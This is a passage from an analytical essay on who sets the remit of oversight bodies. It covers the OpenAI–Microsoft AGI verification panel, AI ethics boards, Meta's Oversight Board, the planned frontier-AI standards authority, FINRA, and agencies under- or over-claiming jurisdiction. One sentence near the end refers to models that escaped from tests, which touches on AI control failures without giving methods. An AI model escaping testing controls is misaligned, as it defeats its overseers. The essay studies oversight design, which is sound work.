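OpenAI's nonprofit board once had a similar power, with far more money at stake. It was to decide when the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from the most valuable models and left them to OpenAI. The board's own organisation therefore had a large interest in the decision.

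The definition is also much vaguer than "major releases". Economists could disagree about which work is economically valuable and what counts as outperforming a human at it. In 2023, the two companies reportedly tried to make the definition more precise by linking AGI to systems that could earn about $100 billion in profit.

In October 2025, as part of OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would still decide first, but its decision would no longer be final. Because the panel would have nothing to verify until OpenAI made a declaration, it could reject a false claim, but nobody could ask it to find that OpenAI had reached AGI without declaring it.

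The same agreement reduced what depended on the panel's finding. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI first. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again, and the revenue payments now run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. With a fixed date in place of the panel's finding, verification lost most of its commercial importance.

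Microsoft obtained an outside panel, and then fixed dates, because it had billions of dollars at risk and OpenAI needed its agreement. No one with comparable bargaining power has a financial interest in whether the Safety and Security Committee may review an internal model. The attorneys general came closest to having that power in 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring, but they lost much of it once the restructuring was complete.

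### Proposals for safety boards

In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier list five things a company must decide about such a board: what it is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it has. The board's responsibilities could include overseeing model releases, reviewing how the company manages risk and interpreting the company's ethical principles. The board could be part of the company or legally separate, like Meta's Oversight Board.

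None of the five choices covers who settles a dispute about the board's own responsibilities. A power to interpret the company's principles comes close, because a board that had it could argue that it extended to the board's charter. The choice of whether the board's decisions are binding also affects these disputes. If a board can only give advice, the company loses little by letting it comment on anything, and disputes about scope are mostly about access to information. If the board can stop a product, the exact wording of its charter becomes worth disputing.

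The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 would make board committees more common. Six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company could comply by creating a committee with a very narrow remit, and the committee would have no legal grounds to complain. The auditor might notice the narrow remit if it could choose which models to examine.

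Companies do write rules for disputes about scope when they deal with outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers outside researchers working inside the company, has separate parts on scoping and resolving disputes. The invented company could write similar rules for its safety board. It could replace "major releases" with "any use of a new model in real work, including by our own staff", which would clearly cover the engineers' model. It could also regularly give the board a list of every large model in training or internal use, so that the board does not depend on the engineers to report unclear cases.

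No wording will anticipate everything, so the charter would still need a rule that the board's interpretation binds the company until someone independent has ruled. The clause on staff and technology in OpenAI's memorandum with California is a usable template. Under that rule, a mistaken interpretation might stop the engineers from using their model for a few weeks, whereas the present charter lets the company keep using the model for as long as it likes by disagreeing with the board.

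## Outside boards created by companies

A company can also create an outside oversight board with its own staff, money and members. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did this with its Oversight Board, which has reviewed the company's decisions about users' posts since October 2020. The Board does not assess AI models, but it publishes its rules and rulings, and it has had six years to learn the limits of its remit.

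When Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Board's charter, its *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) explained that the charter would set the Board's size, scope and power. A trust separates Meta from the Board and pays for the Board's members and staff. Meta appoints the trustees and cannot take back the money it gives the trust.

### Appeals and exclusions

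Under the charter (Oversight Board, 2023), a user who has lost an appeal within Meta can take the case to the Board, whether they posted the content or reported it. The bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) limit the Board to individual posts, photos, videos and comments on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. They exclude messages, marketplace listings, fundraisers, dating content, spam, everything on WhatsApp and Messenger, and any decision about intellectual property or legal obligations. These exclusions apply "unless reassessed in the future by Meta".

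Meta also applies the list. A user needs a reference number to submit a case, and Meta issues one only if the content is eligible. The Board also cannot review a post that is illegal in a country connected to the post if a ruling to allow it could lead to criminal charges or government action against Meta. Meta decides whether a post meets these conditions and must give the Board its reasons, but the bylaws contain no procedure for the Board to overrule that decision.

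The Board chooses freely among eligible cases. A committee of members sets the criteria and picks cases by majority vote, normally within 90 days, and the full Board can override the committee. A panel of five then decides each case, and Meta must carry out the ruling on the post unless that would break the law. The panel can also make recommendations about Meta's wider policies, which Meta must answer within 60 days but may reject.

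The Board needs this freedom because it can hear so few cases. Users had submitted more than 300,000 appeals by April 2021, according to International Business Times. By the end of that year, the total had passed a million and the Board had published 20 decisions, about one for every 50,000 appeals. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026), reports more than 200 decisions by July 2026.

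Although the Board can choose among eligible cases, it cannot make more cases eligible. For example, it could spend a whole year on posts about elections, but it could not hear a user's complaint about a WhatsApp message. The table shows who can change what the Board hears.

| Change | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| The charter | Meta, a majority of the Board and a majority of the trustees, all together |
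| The excluded content and Meta's duties (Article 2 of the bylaws) | Meta, after consulting the Board. Two-thirds of the Board must consent if the change removes a power it already has |
| What users can appeal (Article 3) | Meta, after consulting the Board |
| How the Board selects and reviews cases (part of Article 1) | Two-thirds of the Board, with Meta's consent |
| A single case outside the usual list | Meta, by referring it, if the Board accepts |

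The trustees must also consent to any change that Meta or the Board makes to the bylaws, though they cannot unreasonably refuse. Of the two, therefore, only Meta can widen the Board's remit without the other's consent.

The Board's protection against losing powers is also incomplete. The Board can block Meta from removing a power under Article 2, but Article 3 lists what users can appeal, and Meta can amend that article after consulting the Board. Meta could not abolish user appeals this way, because no bylaw may contradict the charter, but it might be able to remove comments or Threads from the list, since the charter does not specify which kinds of content users can appeal.

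### A case that Facebook thought was over

The Board has ruled on its own remit at least once against the company's wishes. In 2020 Facebook's software removed a Brazilian user's Instagram post about breast cancer because some of the photographs showed nipples. The company restored the post after the Board selected the case. It then argued that the Board should drop the case, because the charter covers disagreements between users and Facebook, and this user and Facebook now agreed.

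In January 2021 the Board held that the disagreement had to exist only when the user finished Facebook's own appeals process. The company's reading would have let Facebook avoid a ruling on any embarrassing mistake by correcting it once the Board took an interest.

The charter lets the Board interpret Meta's content policies but does not mention interpreting the charter itself, so the Board was using a power that nobody had expressly given it. Facebook accepted the result. The bylaws now include a procedure for short "summary decisions" when Meta has already reversed its decision.

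### The Trump suspension

On 7 January 2021, the day after a crowd attacked the U.S. Capitol, Facebook suspended President Donald Trump's accounts indefinitely. Users could not appeal account suspensions to the Board, but two weeks later Facebook itself referred the case. It asked whether the indefinite suspension was right and requested advice on suspending political leaders.

In May the Board upheld the decision to suspend Trump but not the indefinite penalty. Facebook's rules let it remove posts, suspend an account for a fixed period or disable it permanently. They did not provide for an open-ended suspension without criteria for lifting it. The Board also refused to choose a penalty itself. It accused Facebook of trying "to avoid its responsibilities" by applying a vague penalty and then asking the Board to resolve the matter. It gave the company six months to apply a defined penalty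 consistent with its rules for other users.

Disputes over remit usually arise because each body wants the power to decide, but here the Board returned a decision that Facebook had offered it. It had good reason to, because choosing a two-year suspension would have meant writing Facebook's rules as well as applying them. But the charter does not clearly provide for the order the Board gave instead. It lets the Board tell the company to allow or remove content, or to uphold or reverse a "designation" that led to a penalty, and an order to reconsider within six months does neither. The Board could have tried to reverse the suspension outright, since it found no basis for it in the rules, but it left the suspension in force while Facebook found a proper penalty.

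Facebook complied without disputing the Board's authority. In June it published a scale of suspensions for public figures, from one month to two years, and gave Trump the maximum, counted from January. It restored his accounts in early 2023.

The Board asked Facebook 46 questions during the case, and the company refused to answer seven and answered two others only in part. The Board asked how the design of the news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts, whether the company had studied the effect of its design choices on the events of 6 January, and whether politicians or their staff had contacted Facebook about suspending Trump.

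The bylaws let Meta refuse a request if it "determines" that the Board does not reasonably need the information, so the company under review decides what is relevant. Without the answers Facebook refused to give, the Board could not say how far Facebook's design had contributed to the violence, and could only recommend that the company investigate. The charter did not put that question outside the Board's remit, but the refusal had much the same effect as if it had.

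### How the remit has grown

At first, users could appeal to the Oversight Board only when Meta removed something. Lawfare's *General Documents* dates the first large extension of the Board's jurisdiction to 13 April 2021, when users gained the right to appeal against posts that Meta had left up. According to the Board's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, it gained the power to put warning screens on posts in 2022. Meta launched Threads in 2023 and later added it to the list of services the Board covers.

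The Oversight Board's reviews most recently expanded to account bans. Meta had no public rulebook for permanent bans, according to Tech Brew's *Meta’s nuclear option could be getting a rulebook* (2026), and it asked the Board for guidance after disabling an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. In *Board to Review for First Time Meta Approach to Disabling Accounts*, the Board welcomed the case as a chance to "expand the types of cases the Board can review". It selected the case on 20 January 2026 and published its decision on 4 June, according to its *Public Comments Portal* (2026).

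In *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, the Oversight Board upheld the ban but criticised Meta for having no option between a permanent ban and waiting for strikes to accumulate under its ordinary system. The Board suggested that a long but fixed suspension might sometimes be fairer. Five years after the Trump case, Meta was again asking the Board about a penalty that Meta's published rules did not properly explain.

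The Board had wanted this extension for some time. Board member Paolo Carozza said in Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* that the Board and Meta had discussed accounts for "well over a year", and that Meta had shown "a willingness to give us access". He thought it was too soon to say whether users would ever be able to appeal suspensions themselves. Until they can, the Board will hear account ban cases only when Meta chooses to refer them.

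Meta has also kept important matters from the Board. In May 2022 it withdrew a request for advice on moderating posts about the war in Ukraine, citing security concerns. In January 2025 it loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States without first consulting the Board. The Board later called the changes hasty, but it had no power to stop them. Under the bylaws, users are still due to gain the right to appeal fact-checkers' ratings, but that right would now be much less useful to Americans.

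Appeals Centre Europe, a newer body that started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust, settles disputes between users and several platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. A public regulator certifies its scope, so platforms cannot narrow it. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and more than half fell within that scope and included enough information to process. European lawmakers gave it a much larger caseload than the Oversight Board's but did not make its decisions binding on platforms. The Board's decisions do bind Meta, but only on the small number of posts that the company agreed to let it review.

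### The comparison with Marbury v. Madison

Legal commentators have compared the Board with courts that established their own power of review, especially the U.S. Supreme Court in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). William Marbury asked the Court to make the government deliver his commission as a justice of the peace. Chief Justice John Marshall held that Marbury was entitled to it but that the Court could not help him, because the statute that let him bring his case directly to the Court conflicted with the Constitution. In giving up this small power, the Court claimed the much larger power to refuse to apply unconstitutional statutes.

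The Trump decision resembles Marbury v. Madison. The Board declined to choose Trump's penalty but claimed authority to make Facebook follow clear rules in choosing it. The Board also has some of the protection that Marshall had, because Meta cannot change the charter without the Board's agreement, just as Congress could not change the Constitution by itself.

The comparison works less well for the rules the Board applies. Meta writes its own content policies and can rewrite them after any ruling it dislikes. The Board partly avoids this problem by also relying on international human rights law, which Meta cannot amend, but Meta can reject the resulting recommendations. Meta had answered 326 recommendations by December 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Yoshino and Lemos report that Meta has adopted about three-quarters of the Board's recommendations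 in whole or in part, by the Board's own count. That is a good record for advice, but it does not show how many of them Meta would have adopted anyway.

Meta also reviews how well the Board works before deciding how much more to give the trust that funds it. After Marbury v. Madison in 1803, the Supreme Court did not strike down another federal statute until 1857, so six years may be too short to judge whether the Board has established anything lasting. The breast cancer case is the Board's clearest success so far, but in that case it defended jurisdiction that its charter had already defined.

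### A similar board for AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos argue that AI companies should create bodies like theirs before a disaster forces them to. They think legislation alone is too slow, and that an outside board could issue reasoned, public decisions on whether a company was keeping to its stated values. They want the board to have money that the company cannot take back, members from around the world with fixed terms, control over its own membership, and power to make some binding decisions. They single out Anthropic, whose Long-Term Benefit Trust they consider innovative but opaque.

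Their list also includes "a defined remit that is adaptable to the company's dynamic challenges", but they do not say who should define or adapt it. This omission is surprising because, in their own experience at Meta, adapting the remit has meant waiting for the company's permission. They do want to prevent the company from changing the board's standards whenever it finds them inconvenient, and the same principle could apply to the board's scope. As members of the Board, they have some interest in presenting its model as a success.

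An AI company that copied Meta's bylaws would have another problem. When Meta removes a post, the person who wrote it knows and has a reason to complain, but engineers who use the company's internal model have no such reason. A board that depended on appeals would never hear about the model, and one that depended on referrals would hear only if the company chose to raise the matter. A right to open its own cases would be more useful to the board than a long list of things that outsiders could appeal.

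### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would oversee several companies. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

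As of early December 2026, none of the three companies appears to have announced a launch, so SAFA is best treated as a plan. It is separate from the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2023 (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*). The Forum had its own difficulty with scope because it defined frontier models as ones that exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models", a definition that no existing model could meet if read literally.

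SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The Chinese journalist 李 (2026), citing The Information, reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that SAFA would also write the criteria that decide which models need evaluation. In effect, it would set and apply the limits of its own remit. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round, but could come within SAFA's standards later if their models became capable enough. The companies have not yet decided who can join or whether SAFA will test models itself.

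Criteria based on capability would let SAFA cover the hypothetical distilled model without counting training operations. SAFA could also change the criteria after seeing the model's results. A developer that objected would presumably have to complain to SAFA itself, because nobody has described an appeal to anyone else.

### The comparison with FINRA

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the plan's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Like FINRA, the new body would be run by industry, but FINRA does not determine its own jurisdiction. Federal statutes define brokers and dealers and require nearly all of those that deal with the public to join FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, must approve most of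 FINRA's new rules after a public comment period. The SEC can also overturn FINRA's penalties, and a firm that loses at the SEC can take its case to a federal appeals court. In 2012, FINRA supported a bill that could have extended its authority to investment advisers, but Congress did not pass it.

These checks have limited FINRA's power in practice. In 1990 FINRA's predecessor filed a rule that let it sue members in court for unpaid fines, and described the rule as a minor one that could take effect without the SEC's prior approval. FINRA later relied on the rule to try to collect a $1 million fine from a brokerage. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never given FINRA the power to bring such lawsuits, and that the rule was invalid because FINRA's predecessor had skipped the normal procedure. In 2024 another appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm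 before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion.

The companies originally wanted SAFA to have federal oversight too. According to Stan, that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the heads of Meta and Nvidia think companies should take responsibility for the safety of their own products.

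No law would force companies to join SAFA at first, so supporters could argue that it needs less supervision than FINRA, but joining might not stay voluntary. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body in July 2026. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that he wanted companies to submit models voluntarily at first, and later to be required to pass the body's tests before selling them in the United States. If Congress agreed, criteria that three companies had written for themselves could set the limits of a legal duty for everyone.

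### Rivals and the boundary

Critics of the plan fear that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, especially those that publish their models' weights. A company that gives its model away may have little money for audits. SAFA could also hurt a rival by leaving it out, because large customers might insist on models that SAFA has evaluated.

In 1980 a private American fire-safety association was about to let builders use plastic pipe for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. Because many local governments copied the association's code into law, the vote kept plastic pipe out of much of the market. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel companies had no immunity from antitrust law, which forbids companies to restrict competition unfairly.

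The best reply is the design Hassabis proposed. Most of the board would be independent technical experts, with seats for industry, government and open-source developers. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt, and the tests would apply to all other frontier models, open or closed, from any country. The reported first round also fits this reply, since it would burden the founders and spare many of their competitors.

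But Hassabis's proposal included government backing, which the later plan reportedly dropped, and the companies have not said whether independent members will still hold a majority. An exemption for start-ups would also exempt the distilled model if a start-up had trained it, however capable it was. Independent experts would still have to choose between protecting small companies and covering every dangerous model, though they would have less to gain from the choice than the founders would.

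Antitrust law could provide an outside check, because a rival that SAFA treated unfairly could sue. But such a case would take years, and the court would ask whether the boundary harmed competition, not whether it covered the right models. The threat of lawsuits could also discourage useful cooperation. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly to set standards, which may make their cooperation somewhat easier to defend politically, but a voluntary accord cannot exempt them from antitrust law. If Congress wanted to protect SAFA from such lawsuits, it could require a public agency to approve the criteria in return.

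## Whether self-judging bodies claim too much or too little

The four views rest on different guesses about how a body will err. People who want courts to decide afresh mostly expect the body to claim too much. Article 16 of the Model Law reflects the same expectation, because it allows quick court review only when a tribunal rules that it has jurisdiction. People who would let the body's own ruling stand expect judges to make worse mistakes than experts, and people who would fix the boundary in advance distrust both. If regulators and safety boards mostly claim too little, courts that hear only complaints about over-claiming will miss most of these bodies' mistakes.

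### Reasons to expand and reasons to hold back

The economist William Niskanen set out the best-known theory of over-claiming in 1971. He argued that officials gain staff and prestige from a larger budget, so agencies tend to grow larger than the public would want. On this theory, the hypothetical regulator would like the law to cover the distilled model, because supervising more developers would help it justify a larger budget.

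But a legislature sets the budget, and it may not provide extra money when a regulator has twice as many developers to supervise. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in 1989 that agency heads often care more about autonomy than size, and turn down work that could bring conflict or embarrassment. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades, partly because he feared that dealers would bribe his agents. An AI regulator might similarly decide that a model is outside its remit if supervising it would mean a long court fight over test results.

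The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often gain control of the agencies that regulate them, because a company has far more at stake in a rule than any member of the public. Economists call this capture, and it can be worse when the industry funds the agency. The U.S. Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and the largest, Washington Mutual, paid more than a tenth of the office's budget. The office did little about the bank's risky mortgages before the bank failed in 2008, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish it.

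Yet the office didn't claim too little jurisdiction. In 2007 it took on Countrywide, a large mortgage lender that had left another regulator. Because the office earned fees from the banks it supervised, it had a reason to take on more of them and to treat them leniently. Arbitrators also earn fees from the cases they keep, but a company safety board usually earns nothing extra by reviewing another model. Money from the companies a body oversees can therefore lead it to claim too much or too little jurisdiction, depending on whether each new case brings in more money.

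### Tobacco and greenhouse gases

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over tobacco, after denying since its creation that it had any. Its statute covers drugs and devices "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The FDA concluded that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. It banned sales to anyone under 18, required shops to check the age of buyers under 27, and restricted advertising.

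Tobacco manufacturers, retailers and advertisers sued, and they easily showed that the dispute concerned them because the rules restricted their businesses. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the FDA had no authority over tobacco as companies normally sold it. The statute required the FDA to keep unsafe products off the market, and the FDA had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. If the FDA had authority over tobacco, it would apparently have had to ban cigarettes, which the majority thought Congress could not have wanted. Congress had also passed six tobacco laws since 1965, knowing that the FDA denied having this authority.

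Lawyers treat the case as an example of an agency claiming too much jurisdiction, but four justices thought the FDA was right. If they were correct, the agency had claimed too little for more than half a century before changing its position. When the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health asked it to regulate cigarettes in 1977, the FDA refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1980. Congress gave the FDA the authority in 2009, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*.

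The second case began in October 1999, when 19 private organisations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards for any "air pollutant" from new vehicles that, in its judgement, contributes to pollution likely to endanger public health or welfare. In 1998 the agency's chief lawyer had concluded that it had authority to regulate carbon dioxide. In September 2003, under a new president, the EPA rejected the petition, saying that it had no authority over greenhouse gases and that regulating them would be unwise even if it did.

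In *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the EPA had the authority to regulate greenhouse gases, which the agency had denied. The majority found the statute unambiguous because it defines an air pollutant to include "any physical, chemical" or other substance that enters the air. The EPA had also argued that it should hold back even if it had the authority, but the majority held that the statute left little room for such restraint. The agency could decline to act only if it found that the gases did not contribute to climate change, or gave a reasonable explanation of why it could not or would not decide whether they did.

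The EPA had cited the tobacco ruling, which found that another agency had claimed too much authority, to argue that it lacked authority itself. It said Congress would not have handed it such an important question without saying so clearly. The majority answered that limits on car emissions were nothing like a ban on cigarettes, and that the EPA had never denied its authority before the refusal at issue.

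The EPA has since made that kind of argument again. In February 2026 it concluded that the Clean Air Act did not let it regulate vehicle emissions to address climate change, and it repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* reports that the agency relied partly on the *Loper Bright* ruling against deference. Seventeen health and environmental organisations sued within a week, and a coalition including 24 states followed in March.

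The EPA thus claimed the authority in 1998, denied it in 2003, used it from 2009 and denied it again in 2026. Each reversal came after the presidency changed parties. The agency's view of its remit followed the policy of the government it served, a pattern that a general desire for more power or less work would not explain.

### Why under-claiming is harder to challenge

The tobacco companies could sue as soon as the FDA acted, but the environmental groups had to get a decision first, so they filed a petition and waited almost four years for an answer. Without a petition there might have been nothing to review. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that courts cannot ordinarily review an agency's choice not to enforce the law against someone. The majority in *Massachusetts* treated refusals of petitions for new rules differently because they are rarer, depend more on legal questions and come with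 a public explanation, but it described review of them as "extremely limited".

A challenger must also show a concrete injury that the agency helped cause and a court could help repair. Climate change affects almost everyone, and the EPA argued that nobody could sue over harm so widespread. The majority relied on Massachusetts, which had joined the case and was losing coastal land to rising seas. It said a state deserved "special solicitude" when defending its territory, and it didn't need to decide whether the private groups could have sued alone. Chief Justice John Roberts and three other justices would have dismissed the case, leaving the complaint to Congress and the president. States cannot count on the same treatment now, since the Court held in 2023 that Texas and Louisiana could not sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants.

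Winning against the EPA also achieved less than winning against the FDA. The tobacco companies' victory ended the FDA's rules, but the ruling against the EPA only required it to reconsider the petition on proper grounds. The EPA did not find that greenhouse gases endangered the public until December 2009, a decade after the groups had petitioned it.

Someone who thought the hypothetical regulator had wrongly left out the distilled model would face the same obstacles. A rival developer might be able to show lost sales, but a hospital that feared criminals would use the model to attack its computers would struggle to show an injury before an attack. And if the regulator never opened a file on the model, the hospital might have no decision to challenge.

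### Counting tribunals' rulings

The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank, administers claims by foreign investors against governments. Under its founding treaty, each tribunal decides whether it has jurisdiction over a case, and no national court reviews that decision. A separate committee can annul an award if the tribunal manifestly exceeded its powers. ICSID arbitrators have a financial interest in keeping cases, and this limited review gives them unusual freedom to act on it.

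Bodies that judge their own jurisdiction do turn cases away. ICSID reports that tribunals declined jurisdiction in 11 percent of the disputes they decided in 2025. The figure for the year to June 2026 was 18 percent, according to law firm HSF Kramer's summary, *ICSID caseload statistics 2026* (2026). The rise may mean little because the numbers are small. In an earlier year, tribunals declined jurisdiction in 5 of 46 decided cases, according to Mondaq's *ICSID Releases Its 2024 Annual Report*. If those 46 were a random sample, the long-run rate could plausibly be between about 5 and 23 percent.

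These figures rule out the crudest version of the theory about fees, in which arbitrators never give up a case, but they don't show whether the right rate would have been 5 percent or 40. ICSID's staff refuse to register claims that are plainly outside its jurisdiction, so those never reach a tribunal. More than a third of the cases that ended in the year to June 2026 settled or stopped before an award. When a tribunal rejects some claims for lack of jurisdiction and decides the rest, the statistics can also list the case as one in which it upheld or rejected the investor's claims.

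The English figures come closer to measuring mistakes, because a judge with no fees at stake re-examines the arbitrators' ruling on their own jurisdiction. *The Commercial Court Report 2024–2025* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026) gives the results of these challenges, which are brought under section 67 of the Arbitration Act.

| Result of the challenge | Filed in 2023–24 | Filed in 2024–25 |
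|---|---|---|
| Successful | 3 | 0 |
| Dismissed or otherwise unsuccessful | 10 | 8 |
| Discontinued or transferred | 6 | 1 |
| Still pending | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 24 | 21 |

Judges therefore upheld 3 of the 21 challenges they had decided, or one in seven. 39 Essex Chambers' *Arbitration Act 1996* put the success rate at around 5 percent for a number of years, both for these challenges and for complaints of serious irregularity. Part of the difference comes from the choice of denominator, since three successes are 7 percent of the 45 challenges filed. Counts also change as pending cases finish. Mondaq's *English High Court Evaluates Usual Authority As Part Of Section 67 Challenge* cites an earlier count for 2023–24 of one success in eight decisions, which has since become three in 13.

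The case in that article resembles the invented dispute over turbines. A man signed an agreement on behalf of companies that had not authorised him to, and the High Court set aside the award against the companies because the arbitrators had no jurisdiction over them.

If English arbitrators often kept cases they had no right to hear, more challenges to their rulings would probably succeed. The success rate therefore gives some support for letting arbitrators rule first, but the support is limited because parties choose which rulings to challenge. Some file hopeless challenges to delay payment, which lowers the success rate. Others have a good objection but settle or cannot afford to go to court. The published figures also don't separate rulings that claimed jurisdiction from rulings that declined it.

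### Agencies with and without deference

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) examined 1,558 interpretations of statutes by American agencies that federal appeals courts had reviewed. The interpretations came from decisions between 2003 and 2013 that cited the *Chevron* doctrine of deference. The courts upheld 71 percent of the interpretations and applied the doctrine to 77 percent. Agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when the courts applied it. These figures work out to a success rate of about 77 percent with deference and a little over 50 percent without.

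Courts did not defer at random, so deference may have saved fewer than the one in four disputed interpretations that the gap suggests. A judge who thought an agency was right could cite *Chevron* without showing that the agency's reading was the best one, or could call the statute clear if the agency seemed wrong. A post on the blog Federal Tax Procedure (2025) argues that many courts that deferred had really found the agency's reading the best one. If so, part of the gap reflects the strength of the agencies' arguments. Courts also varied in how often they applied the doctrine. In the draft that the Federalist Society's *Chevron Deference in the Circuit Courts* describes, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied it to 88.9 percent of its cases, more than any other circuit.

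The headline figures also don't separate broad readings of an agency's authority from narrow ones. An agency counted as winning whenever a court deferred to it, whether it had claimed more authority or denied having it. The study therefore doesn't show whether agencies tend to read their authority broadly or narrowly. It is evidence that the standard of review matters in the appeals courts, though Barnett and Walker suspect it matters less in the Supreme Court.

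### Errors that leave no lawsuit

Suppose a regulator rules on 200 models near the boundary of its jurisdiction, wrongly claiming 10 and wrongly excluding 30. The developers of the 10 sue and win, but nobody sues over the 30. The court records would then contain 10 cases of over-claiming and none of under-claiming, although the regulator under-claimed three times as often.

The cases people do bring are also unusual. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein, two scholars of law and economics, showed that when both sides can predict the result, they tend to settle to save the cost of a trial, so courts mostly see close cases. A regulator that claims far too much authority and one that rarely overclaims could end up with similar records in court, because their opponents would adjust which disputes they take there.

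There is also no independent standard for judging whether a body has claimed too much or too little jurisdiction. Court rulings are the usual substitute, but the Supreme Court decided both the tobacco case and the greenhouse gas case by a single vote. If one justice had voted differently in each, the FDA's claim to regulate tobacco and the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases would both have been upheld.

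### What to expect from AI regulators and safety boards

An AI regulator faces pressure to claim both too much jurisdiction and too little, and the balance probably changes with events. In quiet periods, a shortage of engineers and the prospect of a lawsuit against a rich company are reasons to leave alone a model that may fall outside its jurisdiction. After a serious incident, officials have more to fear from doing nothing. The European Commission's record so far fits this guess. It has apparently designated no model below its computing threshold, but it took a broad view of its authority over the models that escaped from tests. This is thin evidence, because the Commission's enforcement powers are only months old and perhaps no smaller model deserved designation.

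Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments use AI rules to compete with one another and that companies sometimes try to capture those rules. A regulator under such pressure might read its remit narrowly for domestic companies and broadly for foreign ones. Averaged across all its cases, it would then seem to claim neither too much jurisdiction nor too little.

Most incentives push a safety board inside a company towards a narrow remit. Its reviews can delay a product, its members may be chosen by the people waiting for that product, and taking on more work does not increase its budget. OpenAI's narrow readings of its own rules in the disputes over GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex are consistent with this, although the company made those readings and no safety board is known to have ruled on them. Members with a public reputation to protect may resist these incentives. Meta's Oversight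 Board, whose funding Meta cannot take back, insisted on deciding the breast cancer case and later pressed to review account bans. One board is weak evidence, but it suggests that whether a board claims too much or too little depends as much on who pays and appoints its members as on who wrote its charter.

Better records could replace some of this guesswork. A regulator could log every borderline model, including those it left out, with the evidence and its reasons. An independent reviewer could then judge a sample of these cases without seeing the regulator's decisions. Suppose the regulator had ruled 40 models inside its remit and 400 outside, and the reviewer rechecked all 40 and a random 100 of the others. If the reviewer disagreed about 4 of the first group (10%) and 5 of the second (5%), the estimate would be 4 over-claims and, scaled up to all 400 exclusions, 20 under-claims. The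 sampling error would be large, with anything from about 9 to 45 under-claims plausible, but it would be fairly clear that under-claims were more common. A second reviewer would help to show whether the regulator was biased or the boundary was so vague that any two people would disagree.

The log would still miss models that nobody reported. For a company board, the best starting point would be the company's computing records, which should show every large model in training or internal use, reported or not. An auditor could compare those records with the list of models the board reviewed, and check whether the board reads its charter narrowly more often in the weeks before a launch.

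A published list of covered models, such as the one the EU's AI Act requires, is less useful for checking whether a regulator claims too little jurisdiction, because it includes only models over which the regulator has claimed jurisdiction. Outsiders would also need to know which providers had persuaded the Commission to exempt their models, and on what evidence.

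## When a check from outside is needed

Outside review takes time and money, and a regulator that had to defend every ruling on its jurisdiction would have little of either left for supervising models. Review is most worthwhile when the body stands to gain from a particular answer, a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to undo, the people it would harm cannot complain, and a reviewer exists who is competent, independent and fast enough.

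### Interest, stakes, silence and a reviewer

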